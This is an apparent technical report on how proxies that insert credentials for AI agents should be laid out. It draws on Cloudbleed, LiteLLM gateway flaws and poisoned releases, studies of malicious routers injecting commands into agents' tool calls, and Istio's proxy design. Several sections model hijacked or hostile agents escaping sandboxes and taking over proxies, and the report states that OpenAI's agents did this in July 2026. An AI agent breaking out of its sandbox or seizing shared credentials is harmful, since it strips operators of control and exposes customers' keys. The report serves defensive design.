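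Some of Cloudflare's features modify web pages as they pass through. The program that did this checked only for the exact end of a page's data, and certain malformed pages made it skip past that point. It then read neighbouring memory and added the contents to the page it was sending. The flaw was harmless for years until Cloudflare added a second page-processing program that changed how data reached the first.

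The leak could have begun on 22 September 2016. At first, fewer than 180 sites had the malformed pages and settings that triggered the bug, but a change on 13 February 2017 raised the number to 6,457. According to Cloudflare's *Quantifying the Impact of "Cloudbleed"* (2017), visitors triggered the bug about 605,000 times before that change and 637,000 times in the five days after it. Cloudflare stopped most of the leakage within 47 minutes of receiving the details and all of it within seven hours. But search engines had already cached some of the leaked pages, and Cloudflare had more than 80,000 cached pages removed, which contained data from about 150 of its customers.

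The bug could leak a customer's data if it was in memory next to another customer's faulty page, even if the first customer had neither the faulty settings nor malformed pages. Customers with the most traffic were therefore the most exposed. In a sample of cached pages, Cloudflare found an average of 0.44 cookies and 0.04 authorisation headers or tokens per leak, and no passwords. If that sample represents all 1.24 million leaks, they included roughly 50,000 authorisation headers or tokens. An agent proxy adds a credential to a large share of the requests it handles, so the same bug there would probably expose keys more often.

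Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had exploited the bug, but its detailed logs covered only 1 per cent of requests and began on 8 February. For the earlier months it had to rely on hourly totals and crash records, so a careful attacker could have gone undetected.

The bug could not reach customers' TLS private keys, because Cloudflare terminated TLS connections in a separate process with its own memory. But the leaking process held a private key that protected connections between Cloudflare's own machines, and that key leaked.

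### What each kind of separation would have stopped

A service can separate its tenants with a rule in its code, or run each tenant's requests in a different process, isolate or virtual machine. An isolate, which is what Cloudflare Workers run in, is a compartment with its own variables inside a larger process. Ordinary code in one isolate can't read another's data, but all the isolates in a process rely on the same program, and a memory bug in that program can expose one isolate's data to another.

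The table assumes that each process, isolate or virtual machine serves one tenant and has only that tenant's keys, connections and cache.

| Failure | Lookup rule | Separate process | Separate isolate | Separate virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key chosen by destination alone | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| ChatGPT's reused connections | Stopped only by also checking who owns the returned data | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
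| MCP responses sent to the wrong client | Stopped if the table includes the client | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| LiteLLM's mistaken identities | Not stopped | Not stopped if a shared front end identifies callers | Same as process | Same as process |
| Cloudflare's memory leak | Not stopped | Stopped | Probably not stopped | Stopped |
| Global secret, or one credential for several tenants | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |

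Separate processes would have stopped most of these failures. Virtual machines would have stopped no others in the table, because none involved an attacker running code in the proxy and breaking out of a process. A virtual machine's separate kernel would matter a great deal against an attacker who could do that.

LiteLLM's flaw shows that a proxy can keep agents apart only if it first identifies the caller correctly. If a shared front end misidentifies agent A as agent B, it will send A's request to B's process, which will attach B's key as designed. Giving each agent its own listener avoids this error because the front end doesn't have to interpret a token to identify the caller.

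Running a process for every agent comes close to running a separate proxy for each, and requires similar extra infrastructure. Infisical's *Security & Architecture* describes a coarser separation, in which each proxy belongs to one organisation and that organisation's agents share it under separate machine identities. A memory leak like Cloudflare's could then expose one agent's keys to another agent in the same organisation, but not to agents in other organisations.

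## When the intermediary itself is compromised or dishonest

The leaks at ChatGPT and Cloudflare came from bugs in services that their operators controlled throughout. Someone hostile who controls a shared intermediary can choose which agents to spy on and change what those agents receive. They may be the operator, or they may have broken into a running gateway or put malicious code in its software before anyone installed it.

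Most of the public evidence is about model gateways, especially LiteLLM, the open-source gateway whose caching flaw could let one caller inherit another's session. TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* reports that LiteLLM supports some 140 model providers. A company that uses it typically stores a key for each provider it pays. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* reports 97 million downloads a month. Software this popular attracts both researchers and attackers, so the number of flaws found in LiteLLM doesn't show that it is less secure than its competitors.

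### Breaking into a running gateway

Researchers at the security company Check Point found two flaws in the LiteLLM gateway that anyone with an ordinary account could exploit. CVE-2026-35029 was a missing permission check. ITPro reports that even a user with read-only access could reach the administrative functions and from there read files on the server, replace the administrator's credentials and make the gateway download and run code. CVE-2026-59823 let a user redirect one of the gateway's outgoing requests to a server of their choice, which then received the provider's key because the gateway attached it as usual.

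TechRadar reports severity scores of 8.7 out of 10 for the permission flaw and 5.3 (medium) for the redirection flaw. The lower score probably understates the danger to a gateway that many agents share, because an attacker could collect the provider keys, the most valuable things the gateway holds, without taking it over.

Check Point considers every version before 1.83.9 exposed to both flaws and advises anyone running one to upgrade. LiteLLM says it had already fixed CVE-2026-35029 in version 1.83.0, and stresses that an attacker needed a valid key for the gateway. That condition is much less reassuring when the gateway's users are agents rather than employees, because every agent behind the gateway has such a key and a stranger's text can hijack the agent. Credential injection doesn't fully solve this, because a request to an administrative function still arrives with a valid key unless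 the injecting proxy blocks that function.

If a gateway has an unpatched flaw of this kind, the chance that an agent takes over the proxy (*r* in the earlier estimate) may be close to the chance that it leaks keys from its own sandbox (*p*). A model gateway usually holds one set of provider keys for all its users, so an unpatched gateway may protect those keys little better than copying them into every sandbox would. It also exposes every agent's prompts.

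Gateways upgraded to 1.83.9 soon needed further updates. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes another way for someone with an ordinary account to gain full control, which LiteLLM finished fixing in version 1.83.14 on 25 April. In June, LiteLLM announced a fix for a flaw that, in some configurations, let someone with no account reach management functions.

Many operators make an attack easier still. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes a scan by the cloud-security company Wiz of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways reachable from the internet. Nearly one in ten required no login or accepted a default master key, which is the gateway's administrator credential. Hundreds had a flaw that let a caller open a session with any made-up token. Wiz also found that a logged-in user could run code on the server with full administrator rights.

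Fixes reach these gateways slowly and don't always work. etn.se's *AI:s säkerhetspatch knäcktes på en sekund* reports that the security company TrendAI examined 4,459 exposed LiteLLM installations and found that 65 per cent ran a version older than the patch for a flaw that attackers were already exploiting. TrendAI then bypassed the patch, which an AI system had helped to write, in under a second. According to Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel*, the company's decoy servers received more than 2,000 requests between April and June 2026 that tried to make LiteLLM send out its own master key. LiteLLM had fixed the original flaw in 2024, but most of the requests used a variant that the fix did not cover.

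These surveys cover only gateways on the open internet. Putting a gateway on an internal network blocks outsiders, but the agents it serves can still reach it.

An agent is unlikely to notice that an intruder has compromised its gateway, because its requests still get normal answers. The operator might see an unfamiliar administrator account or an unexpected outgoing connection, although an intruder with full control can edit the logs. If the intruder takes only a provider key and uses it elsewhere, the best evidence is in the provider's records, where the key's owner may find requests their agents didn't make.

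### The poisoned release of March 2026

Attackers can also reach a gateway through its software updates. On 19 March 2026, the criminal group TeamPCP published a malicious version of Trivy, an open-source security scanner. LiteLLM's build system installed that version automatically, and it stole the tokens LiteLLM used to publish packages. Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* reports that TeamPCP used those tokens on 24 March to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to the Python Package Index (PyPI).

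Dholakia and Jaffer, who run LiteLLM, say the two versions were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. They still advised anyone who had installed or upgraded the package before 16:00 to check which version they had. A company with its own package proxy would also have had to check the proxy's cache, which can keep supplying a file after the public registry has removed it.

The malware searched for environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords, and sent what it found to a domain that looked like LiteLLM's. Callum McMahon of FutureSearch was the first to raise the alarm. He noticed it because the package caused havoc on his computer, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026). Malware that caused less disruption might have stayed available for much longer.

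Users of the official container image were unaffected because it uses fixed versions of its dependencies and did not fetch the new packages. Many working gateways therefore never ran the malicious code. Much of the damage was on build machines, which automatically assemble and test software. A build machine may install LiteLLM only as a dependency of a larger project and never use it to forward a request. But it often holds keys for cloud accounts, code hosts and databases, and the malware could copy all of them.

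In August, the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153 GB archive of 433,909 stolen files. It linked 118,829 dumps from build machines to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of AWS, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. The malware had captured AWS keys, Salesforce client secrets, keys for AI providers and other secrets from running build jobs, so they are not a sample of what passes through a gateway. Malware in a working gateway could also have read prompts and responses, but Hudson Rock's count is not evidence that it did.

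The count also measures exposure, not confirmed breaches. CloudSEK, another security company, reached a similar total of almost 2,500 organisations and stressed that its figure had the same limit. An attacker has to use a stolen key before its owner revokes it, but some owners were slow to do so. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, contacted a large American technology company whose keys were in the data, and it told him it had replaced them all. He tested the keys, as the company's disclosure policy allowed, and found that almost every one still worked.

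### The poisoned release of October 2026

LiteLLM published another malicious version, 1.107.0, on 21 October. In its first updates, it said the attacker had probably taken engineers' GitHub tokens from the logs of an internal gateway. Two days later, Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traced the attack to a master key that had been in a public repository since May. LiteLLM calls this account its "canonical source of truth" and says parts of its earlier updates were inaccurate or incomplete.

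The Vanguard USA reports that someone committed a configuration file to a public repository on 27 May. The file contained the master key for LiteLLM's Agent Platform, an experimental service for running agents. The team spotted the mistake and flagged the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.

LiteLLM had given the platform a GitHub token so that the platform's agents could open pull requests. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and carried all of the owner's permissions. On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, the attacker used the master key to enter the platform and take the token, which gave them owner access to every LiteLLM repository. The Agent Platform was itself a service that held a credential on behalf of agents. If the token had only allowed opening pull requests, the attacker would have gained far less by breaking in.

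The attacker then ran build jobs that collected more secrets, including two engineers' tokens. Releases had needed approval from an account locked to one device, but earlier that week LiteLLM had relaxed the rule to let any two engineers trigger and approve a release. The attacker triggered the release with one stolen token and approved it with the other. Requiring two people protects against one careless or dishonest engineer, but not against someone who has both engineers' tokens.

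Version 1.107.0 was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:20 UTC, according to Wiz, and received about 49,000 downloads. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* gives the end time as 13:23. This time the attack also reached the container images, including those tagged "latest" and "main-stable", from 11:46 to 14:20.

| | 24 March | 21 October |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
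| What let the attacker publish | Publishing tokens stolen by a poisoned scanner | GitHub tokens stolen after LiteLLM failed to revoke a master key |
| Time on PyPI | About 40 minutes | About 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Official container images | Not affected | Malicious for about 2 hours 30 minutes |
| Known scale | Data linked to 2,488 corporate domains | About 49,000 downloads |

Downloads and corporate domains measure different things, so the last row doesn't show which attack was worse. One build system can download a package many times, and a download doesn't prove that the malware found anything. LiteLLM gets about 23 million downloads a week, or roughly 230,000 every 101 minutes on average. If that day was typical, about four in five downloads were of other versions, presumably because many projects specify an older one.

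The October malware ran whenever Python started on an affected machine, even if no program loaded LiteLLM. It looked for cloud and code-host credentials and the login files of coding agents such as Codex and Claude. It also tried to read the provider keys in the gateway's database, which makes it a more direct threat to shared gateways. Socket, the security company that analysed the malware, cautions that these targets show what the attackers wanted, not that they succeeded against any particular gateway.

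About four and a half hours after the first thefts, Wiz saw the attacker testing stolen AWS keys to find out which AI models the keys could access. The keys came from build machines and Kubernetes nodes, the servers in a cluster that run containers. Help Net Security reports that in a few cases the attacker then listed the users, roles and access keys in the victim's account.

After the March attack, LiteLLM began signing its container images so that users could check where an image came from. Signing could not have prevented the October attack because LiteLLM's own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. A valid signature identifies the system that produced a release but doesn't show that the owner controlled that system. LiteLLM replaced its signing key on 23 October, and in November it switched to a method that doesn't rely on a stored key.

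Operators who delay updates leave known flaws open, but those who always install the newest image would have received the malicious one in October. Waiting one day would have avoided both poisoned releases, though attackers can exploit a newly disclosed flaw within days, as they did with OpenInfra's Artifactory server. It seems sensible for operators to wait a day or so before installing routine releases, but to install urgent security fixes as soon as they have checked that the fixes are genuine. Separate gateways would not help if they all installed the same poisoned release.

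LiteLLM now distributes fixes for its most severe flaws through a private registry before it publishes them. It argues that attackers can use AI agents to work out an attack from a public patch before users have upgraded. According to LiteLLM's list of announcements, the registry became available on 12 November.

### Operators who are dishonest from the start

Instead of running their own gateway, many developers buy access from a third-party router because it is cheaper, takes a convenient form of payment or offers models that they can't get in their region. They may not know who operates the router. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that such a router gives each customer its own credential and forwards the requests through provider accounts that the router manages. The customer therefore has no provider keys to expose, but the router reads every prompt, including any secrets in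 it, and can change every answer.

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested how often routers abuse this position. They bought access to 28 paid routers through the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and through Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They looked for malicious code in the returned tool calls, which are the parts of a model's answer that tell the agent's software to run a command or take some other action. They also passed canaries (working credentials that nobody has a legitimate reason to use) through the routers and monitored those credentials for activity.

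| | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Added malicious code to tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Used a planted AWS credential | 0 | 17 |

One router also took cryptocurrency from a wallet whose private key the researchers had exposed to it. Two routers had evasion measures that would have let them pass a short test. According to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, one began altering instructions only after 50 requests, and the other altered only sessions in which the agent ran commands without asking its user.

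The nine routers that added code are about 2 per cent of the 428 tested, but that rate can't be generalised to all routers because the researchers drew their sample from resale markets and free lists, where dishonest operators are probably more common than among established companies. Even if the 28 paid routers had been a random sample, finding one bad router among them would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1 to 18 per cent. The researchers may also have missed some bad routers in their sample because the conditions for an attack never arose.

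The canaries also can't show whether they were used by the router's operator, an intruder, or the owner of another router further along, because a request may pass through several routers and the customer sees only the nearest. Liu and colleagues showed how easily this happens by setting up decoy routers with weak security on 20 domains. Other people found the decoys and sent about 2 billion tokens (the units of text in which providers measure usage) through them. The traffic exposed 99 credentials and included 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which was running commands without asking for approval in 401 of them. An honest operator who buys cheap capacity may therefore be passing customers' work to a stranger.

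A newer study, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), tested 20 relays, another name for third-party routers, that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. It found no confirmed malicious additions in 3,332 responses. But it covered only services with public prices that accepted a credit card or PayPal, and its harmless, one-off requests contained no credentials and ran no tools. If 2 per cent of relays altered commands, a random sample of 20 would include none of them about two times in three. The result is compatible with the earlier one, but the two should not be combined into a single rate because the samples and tests differed.

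Wu and colleagues did find less dramatic problems. Of the 10 relays that charged less than the official price, 7 served at least one model whose answers differed measurably from the official version's, compared with 2 of the 10 that charged the same or more. With so few relays, the gap could be due to chance. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests, and at least one of them billed for the extra tokens. This doesn't prove fraud, because the extra tokens could come from hidden instructions that the relay adds to each request.

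An honest router can also pass traffic to a model host where someone reads it. Between July and November 2026, researchers at the security company Dragos placed unique links and credentials in about two million prompts and sent the prompts through AI hosting companies. Each secret existed in only one prompt, so any use of it proved that someone had read that prompt. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that planted AWS keys turned up in tens of thousands of API calls, and that the theft included prompts marked for no retention. OpenRouter, a large commercial router, dropped three of its providers and says its own systems were not involved.

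### Why an altered response looks genuine

Suppose a model sends a coding agent a command to install a package, and the router changes the package's name to that of a malicious one. The message still has the right format, and the agent's software runs the command as usual.

TLS doesn't reveal the change because the client's connection ends at the router, as it would at any decrypting proxy. TLS verifies only that nobody altered the response after it left the router. Sending the same request directly to the provider wouldn't show whether the router changed the response either, since a model may word its answer differently or choose another command each time.

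A provider could solve this by signing each response with a private key, so that any later change would invalidate the signature. The signature would also have to cover the request, or the router could change the question and return a genuine, signed answer to the wrong one. No provider offered such a guarantee when Liu and colleagues did their study. Signing would also complicate things for honest routers, which often convert answers from one provider's format to another's. Another possible remedy is to run the router in an enclave, a region isolated by the processor that the router's operator can't read or alter.

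Without a signature, the client can still judge whether a command is acceptable. Liu and colleagues tested a gate that blocks anything its policy doesn't allow, a filter for unusual responses and a log that nobody can alter afterwards. A gate that permits only approved packages would stop the swap in the example, but not a harmful command that uses permitted tools. A sandbox limits the damage, as it does for a hijacked agent.

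Some alterations are easy to catch because the client can compare the response with its request. Wu and colleagues sent requests that forbade any tool calls, and four relays returned some anyway. When they repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, none did. The agent's software should therefore enforce its own list of permitted tools instead of relying on the model or the router to follow it.

### Which credentials to replace

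| Who gained control | What to replace | Where to find the list |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder in a running gateway | The master key, the database password, every provider key and the agents' gateway tokens | The gateway's configuration and database |
| The author of a poisoned release | Every secret on any machine that installed it | A search of each machine, including build machines |
| A dishonest router operator | The router's own credential and any secret that agents sent in prompts or command output | The client's logs, if it kept them |

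After someone breaks into a shared gateway, the operator has to replace many credentials but mostly knows which ones. Obsidian Security's list for LiteLLM includes the master key, the database login, every provider key and the key that encrypts stored credentials, which an intruder can also use to decrypt them. If someone took over the decrypting proxy at the company with 1,000 agents and separate credentials for each, the company would have to replace 3,000 credentials as well as the proxy's own. But the proxy can't work without a record of each credential, so the operator can get the list from a backup of the proxy's configuration.

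The malware in a poisoned package takes whatever is on the machine and leaves no such list, so the owner has to work out what was there. Hudson Rock found many files with database passwords and cloud keys but no company name, email address or server name to identify the owner. Some companies may therefore have lost credentials in March without knowing it.

A gateway's list of credentials doesn't include secrets that agents put in their prompts or read from files, and it may also miss copies in logs. In March 2026, LiteLLM fixed a bug that, with some customised filters, wrote callers' full authorisation headers to its spending logs and to monitoring systems. Anyone with access to those logs or systems could read the keys in the headers. An operator who replaced only the credentials in the gateway's database could overlook a key that an agent had supplied in its request.

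Both LiteLLM attacks began with exposed keys that had not been fully replaced. LiteLLM left the master key active from May to October. The March attack started at Aqua, the company behind Trivy. Aqua had replaced its credentials after an earlier break-in, but doing so took a few days. Help Net Security quotes Aqua as saying the attacker could have used a still-valid token to steal the new credentials.

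For a shared gateway, this means disconnecting the compromised copy before giving its replacement any new keys, and revoking all the old keys together. Every agent that depends on the gateway stops meanwhile, so an operator will be tempted to leave the service running and replace the keys gradually. Beaumont's experience suggests finishing by trying each old key to confirm that the provider rejects it.

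## Central, per-host and per-agent proxies compared

An operator can run one central proxy for all agents, one for each host or group, or one for each agent. The more agents share a proxy, the more credentials the operator has to replace if an attacker takes it over. The choice also affects who can attack each proxy and how close the real keys are to the code that agents run.

### Where existing systems fit

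Infisical designed its Agent Proxy to run either as a central proxy or as a per-agent one. In standalone mode, a team shares one long-running proxy on a dedicated machine. In local mode, described in Infisical's *local agent proxy*, the proxy runs on a developer's computer, starts with one agent and stops when that agent exits. Infisical has since replaced Agent Proxy with a product called Agent Vault, though existing set-ups still work.

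*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes another central design, in which a gateway on a separate host approves agents' tool calls and only then inserts the secret. An agent that bypasses the gateway finds no long-lived credentials on its own machine.

Hermes uses the per-host layout. One iron-proxy process serves all the Docker sandboxes on a host and holds a single authority key and every provider key the operator has configured.

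Among per-agent designs, *Caging the Agents* gives each agent a sidecar, a second container that runs beside it. The sidecar holds the credentials and limits the destinations, rate and size of the agent's requests. ZenML's *Credential proxy* describes a demonstration that starts a new proxy container for each run and gives it only the credentials configured for that run.

Cloudflare's design mixes these layouts. Each sandbox has a local proxy and its own certificate authority, but in Cloudflare's simplest example, every sandbox of one type gets the same secret. If the customer's Worker instead looks up each sandbox's key in a common store, anyone who took control of the Worker could presumably look up the other keys. The blast radius therefore depends on what each proxy can fetch as well as on the number of proxies.

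### Two sources of attack

The figures below are illustrative, not measured. They assume the same company, with 1,000 agents that each have three separate credentials, for a total of 3,000. In the per-host layout, 20 hosts run 50 agents each, so each proxy holds 150 credentials.

Suppose attackers come from outside, for instance with an administrator's stolen login, and each proxy independently has a 1 per cent chance of compromise over some period. With $n$ proxies, each holds $3000/n$ credentials, so the expected loss is the same in every layout:

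$$n \times 0.01 \times \frac{3000}{n} = 30$$

Using more proxies creates more targets, but each is worth proportionally less to an attacker. If each of $n$ proxies independently has a 1 per cent chance of being compromised, the chance of at least one compromise is $1-0.99^n$, which rises from 1 per cent with one proxy to nearly 100 per cent with 1,000.

Now suppose the attackers are the agents themselves, and each independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of taking over the proxy it uses. A proxy with $m$ agents falls if any of them succeeds, so across the company the expected loss is

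$$3000 \times (1-0.999^m)$$

| | One central proxy | 20 per-host proxies | 1,000 per-agent proxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials lost per compromise | 3,000 | 150 | 3 |
| Outside attackers: chance of at least one compromise | 1% | 18% | Nearly 100% |
| Outside attackers: expected loss | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Hostile agents: chance of at least one compromise | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| Hostile agents: expected loss | 1,897 | 146 | 3 |

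With outside attackers, the layout changes only how the losses are spread. A company with a central proxy usually loses nothing and occasionally loses everything, while a company with 1,000 proxies can expect about ten small losses. With hostile agents, the layout changes the average loss. Each agent added to a proxy brings three more credentials and one more potential attacker, so the expected loss from a small proxy grows roughly with the square of the number of agents using it. The chance of at least one compromise stays at 63 per cent because the company has the same 1,000 agents however it divides them among proxies.

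If both risks are present, the expected loss is about 1,908 credentials with a central proxy, 175 with per-host proxies and 33 with per-agent proxies. In the per-agent layout, outside attackers account for nearly all of the expected loss, so further protection against them would help most.

Assuming equal odds of compromise favours neither design. A proxy with 3,000 credentials attracts more effort from attackers than one with three, but it probably also gets better defences.

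An average can mislead if some losses matter far more than others. Suppose every agent's GitHub token can read the same private repositories. An outside attacker then needs only one token, so the central proxy is by far the safest, with a 1 per cent chance of leaking any tokens. A company that could tolerate small leaks but not the loss of every customer's keys would prefer 1,000 proxies, because an attacker would have to breach each one separately to get all the keys.

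### Which keys a host's proxy can obtain

The per-host figures assume that each proxy can obtain only the 150 credentials of the agents on its own host. Istio, a service mesh whose proxies encrypt and authenticate traffic between a company's own programs, enforces a similar rule. In Kubernetes, these programs run in pods, small groups of containers, on the cluster's nodes. Istio originally put a sidecar proxy in every pod. In 2022 its developers announced ambient mode, in which one proxy per node, called ztunnel, serves all the pods on that node.

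*Ambient Mode Security Deep Dive* (Jackson, Kohavi and colleagues, 2022) argues that this move also improved security, which challenges the assumption that a separate proxy for each workload gives the best isolation. A sidecar runs in the same pod as the application, so an attacker who takes over the application can also get the sidecar's keys. Istio's *Security Model* tells operators to assume that this will happen. Ztunnel runs in a separate pod, where a compromised application has no control over it.

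Ztunnel holds a separate key for each pod on its node and can get a pod's key only while that pod is running there. It has no cluster-wide key. An attacker who takes over one node's ztunnel can therefore steal the identities of the pods on that node, but can't request those of pods elsewhere.

Jackson and colleagues also argue that ztunnel is less likely than a sidecar to contain a serious flaw, because it handles connections without interpreting the requests inside them. Most past vulnerabilities in Envoy, Istio's sidecar proxy, were in the code that interprets requests.

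This part of the argument doesn't apply to an agent proxy that inserts keys, because that proxy has to interpret requests. It is closer to Istio's waypoints, the separate proxies that handle requests in ambient mode. Jackson and colleagues opposed sharing waypoints between identities, warning that combining several identities' rules and custom code in one proxy could lead to "total proxy compromise". The later *Security Model* is less strict. It allows a waypoint to serve many workloads, notes that a compromised one can read or alter all their traffic, and leaves it to operators to deploy more waypoints if they need stronger isolation.

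Istio's experience therefore supports sharing a simple proxy on each node, but gives little support for sharing one that decrypts traffic. The rule about keys is still useful for agents, because a secret store could release an agent's credentials only to the proxy on that agent's host. This would keep the per-host loss near 150.

Even then, the loss grows the longer the attacker stays. Suppose each host runs 50 agents at a time and each agent finishes in ten minutes. An attacker who stays in the host's proxy for an hour sees about 300 agents and 900 credentials. A new proxy for each agent avoids this build-up, provided an attacker can't keep control from one run to the next.

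Distributing the proxies still leaves a powerful central component. Istio's control service, Istiod, can issue any certificate and change the behaviour of every proxy. According to Istio, compromising Istiod is generally as bad as losing control of the whole cluster, whether the mesh uses sidecars or ztunnels. An agent system with a central secret store has the same weakness.

### When every copy fails together

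Jackson and colleagues also object that a serious flaw in one sidecar can probably be exploited in all the others. This is a common-mode failure, in which one cause defeats many separate copies. The calculations above don't account for it because they treat compromises as independent.

A poisoned update is the simplest case, because 1,000 proxies that install the same malicious release, such as LiteLLM's in 2026, all run the attacker's code. Suppose the chance of such a release is 0.5 per cent, in addition to each proxy's 1 per cent chance of an outside compromise. The company with one central proxy then has about a 1.5 per cent chance of losing all 3,000 credentials. With 1,000 proxies, the chance is two thirds lower, at 0.5 per cent, whereas it was negligible when compromises were assumed to be independent.

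An attacker who exploits a flaw in the proxy software still has to reach each copy, unlike one who poisons a release. One hijacked agent can exploit a flaw in a central proxy and get every credential. With per-agent proxies, the attacker has to hijack many agents, perhaps through a package they all install or a page they all read. Agents that can exchange messages, as OpenAI's did in its package cache, could also pass on a method that worked. The advantage of separate proxies therefore depends partly on isolating the agents from each other.

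Running different proxy software for different groups would limit both kinds of failure. *Technical Report* (2024), a comparison of service meshes, notes that Linkerd uses its own small proxy instead of Envoy, so a flaw in one need not affect the other. But an operator running both would have to follow two sets of security notices, and an attacker who needed only one credential could target the weaker proxy.

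### Separate proxies with shared access

Operators can also create a common point of failure by giving every proxy the same access. Infisical's instructions for running several standalone proxies use one machine identity for all of them, which must be able to read every secret that any of their agents uses. Each proxy keeps only its active agents' secrets in memory and drops them after about ten minutes without a request, but an attacker who compromised one proxy could use the shared identity to fetch the rest.

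Suppose the company ran 20 proxies this way. Each would still have a 1 per cent chance of an outside compromise, but compromising any one would expose all 3,000 credentials. The chance of at least one compromise would be 18.2 per cent, so the expected loss would be about 546 credentials, compared with 30 for a single proxy. With 1,000 such proxies, the company would almost certainly lose all 3,000 credentials. Against hostile agents, the expected loss would be 1,897 credentials in every layout, so splitting the proxy would not help.

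Infisical presents this arrangement as a way to keep the service available, which it does, not as a way to isolate agents. To isolate agents, an operator has to give each group's proxy a separate identity that can read only that group's secrets. Infisical recommends custom roles limited to particular environments and folders, but its quick-start templates grant access to a whole project.

If all the agents use the same three keys, the same arithmetic puts the chance of an outside attack leaking them at 1 per cent with one proxy, 18 per cent with 20 and nearly 100 per cent with 1,000. Copying company-wide keys into every agent's sidecar would therefore be worse than keeping them in one well-protected place.

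Per-agent proxies also differ in their access to the secret store. In ZenML's demonstration, software on the host fetches the credentials and passes them to the proxy when the proxy starts, so the proxy doesn't need its own access. Infisical's local proxy uses the developer's own login, so someone who took over the proxy could presumably read any secret the developer can, including ones the agent never needed. Infisical says placing a permission boundary between developers and themselves "would be theater", which is reasonable for one person's computer but would not suit a platform that runs agents for many customers.

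Sharing a signing key causes a similar problem. *Security Issues and Challenges in Service Meshes* (2020) criticised the meshes of that time for shared encryption keys and keys that never expired. Infisical's standalone proxies limit the danger by leaving the organisation's root key in Infisical and using intermediate certificates that last seven days, one for each proxy. But all the organisation's agents trust the common root, so stealing one proxy's intermediate key would endanger all of them for up to a week. In the local mode on Linux, each run has a new root that no other agent trusts.

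### Secrets on the same machine as hostile code

The most serious argument against local proxies is that they keep secrets on the same host as the agents. If an agent breaks out of its sandbox and takes over the host, it can read the memory of every proxy there. With 50 agents on the host, that exposes 150 credentials, whether the agents share one proxy or each have their own. A central proxy on another machine exposes none of them, although the attacker can still use the 50 agents' access through it until someone cuts off that access.

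Suppose, again for illustration, that each agent has a 0.1 per cent chance of taking over its host and the same chance of taking over its proxy directly. Counting both routes, the expected loss is about 149 credentials with per-agent proxies, 286 with per-host proxies and 1,897 with a central proxy on a separate machine. The central proxy has the lowest expected loss only if an agent's chance of taking it over is below about one in 20,000, roughly a twentieth of the agent's chance of taking over its host.

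That is possible for a small, well-maintained proxy that agents can reach only through one network port, but much less likely for a gateway with a large administrative interface. OpenAI's agents carried out both kinds of attack in July 2026, when they took over a sandbox's host and the shared package proxy.

The comparison also assumes that an agent has a 0.1 per cent chance of taking over its own proxy, which is sometimes too low. If a sidecar is barely separate from its agent, as Istio's developers assume, the chance is much higher. Even so, 63 per cent of agents would have to take over their own sidecars before the expected loss matched the central proxy's 1,897 credentials. Per-agent proxies can lose less despite weaker isolation because each holds only three credentials, while any of 1,000 hostile agents may attack the central proxy and expose all 3,000.

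Infisical's local mode relies on the operating system to keep the agent away from the proxy's files and the developer's keyring, but this barrier can weaken in practice. On a Linux machine that can't give the agent a private network, the proxy still starts, with a warning, and a program that ignores the proxy settings can connect directly to the internet. If the sandbox can't start, Infisical does not run the agent unless the developer turns the sandbox off. On Windows, the agent can only run with the sandbox off.

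An operator can avoid this compromise by giving each agent its own proxy process on machines that run no agents. An attacker who escaped a sandbox would find no keys on the host, and one who took over a proxy would get three credentials unless they also broke out of that process. This design needs as many processes as the per-agent layout and adds a network hop, so it has the highest overhead of the options.

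### Patching, rotation and audit

Jackson and colleagues consider shared proxies easier to patch, and count this as a security advantage. A platform team can update one proxy on each node as part of its regular maintenance. Updating a sidecar, however, means restarting the application beside it, and application teams update at unpredictable times. A central proxy is even simpler to patch. If 1 per cent of updates failed without anyone noticing, a company with 1,000 permanent copies of a proxy would leave ten of them vulnerable.

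This argument is weaker for agents that run for minutes than for those that run for days, because each new agent can start with an up-to-date proxy. Having several copies also lets the operator try an update on a few agents first, while a single central proxy exposes all of them to a bad release at once.

Changing a credential is easiest when every proxy regularly checks a common store. Infisical's standalone proxies fetch new keys when they check permissions every 60 seconds, although two proxies may briefly use different versions of a key. With 1,000 active agents, this would require about 17 refreshes a second, and Infisical warns operators of large fleets about its rate limits. Nous Research's Hermes reads keys only at start-up, so changing one would require 20 restarts in the example. ZenML's proxy gets its credentials at the start of a run, so a new key would reach only later runs.

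A central proxy also makes rules more consistent. Infisical's *Agent Vault*, the announcement of an earlier open-source version, argues that one proxy layer can apply the same allowlists, rate limits, logging and credential scopes to every tool an agent uses. Some rules also need a central count. If the company wants to spend no more than $1,000 a day on model calls, it can't give each of 1,000 separate proxies a $1,000 limit, because their combined spending could exceed the total. A $1 limit for each would stop busy agents while leaving most of the budget unused.

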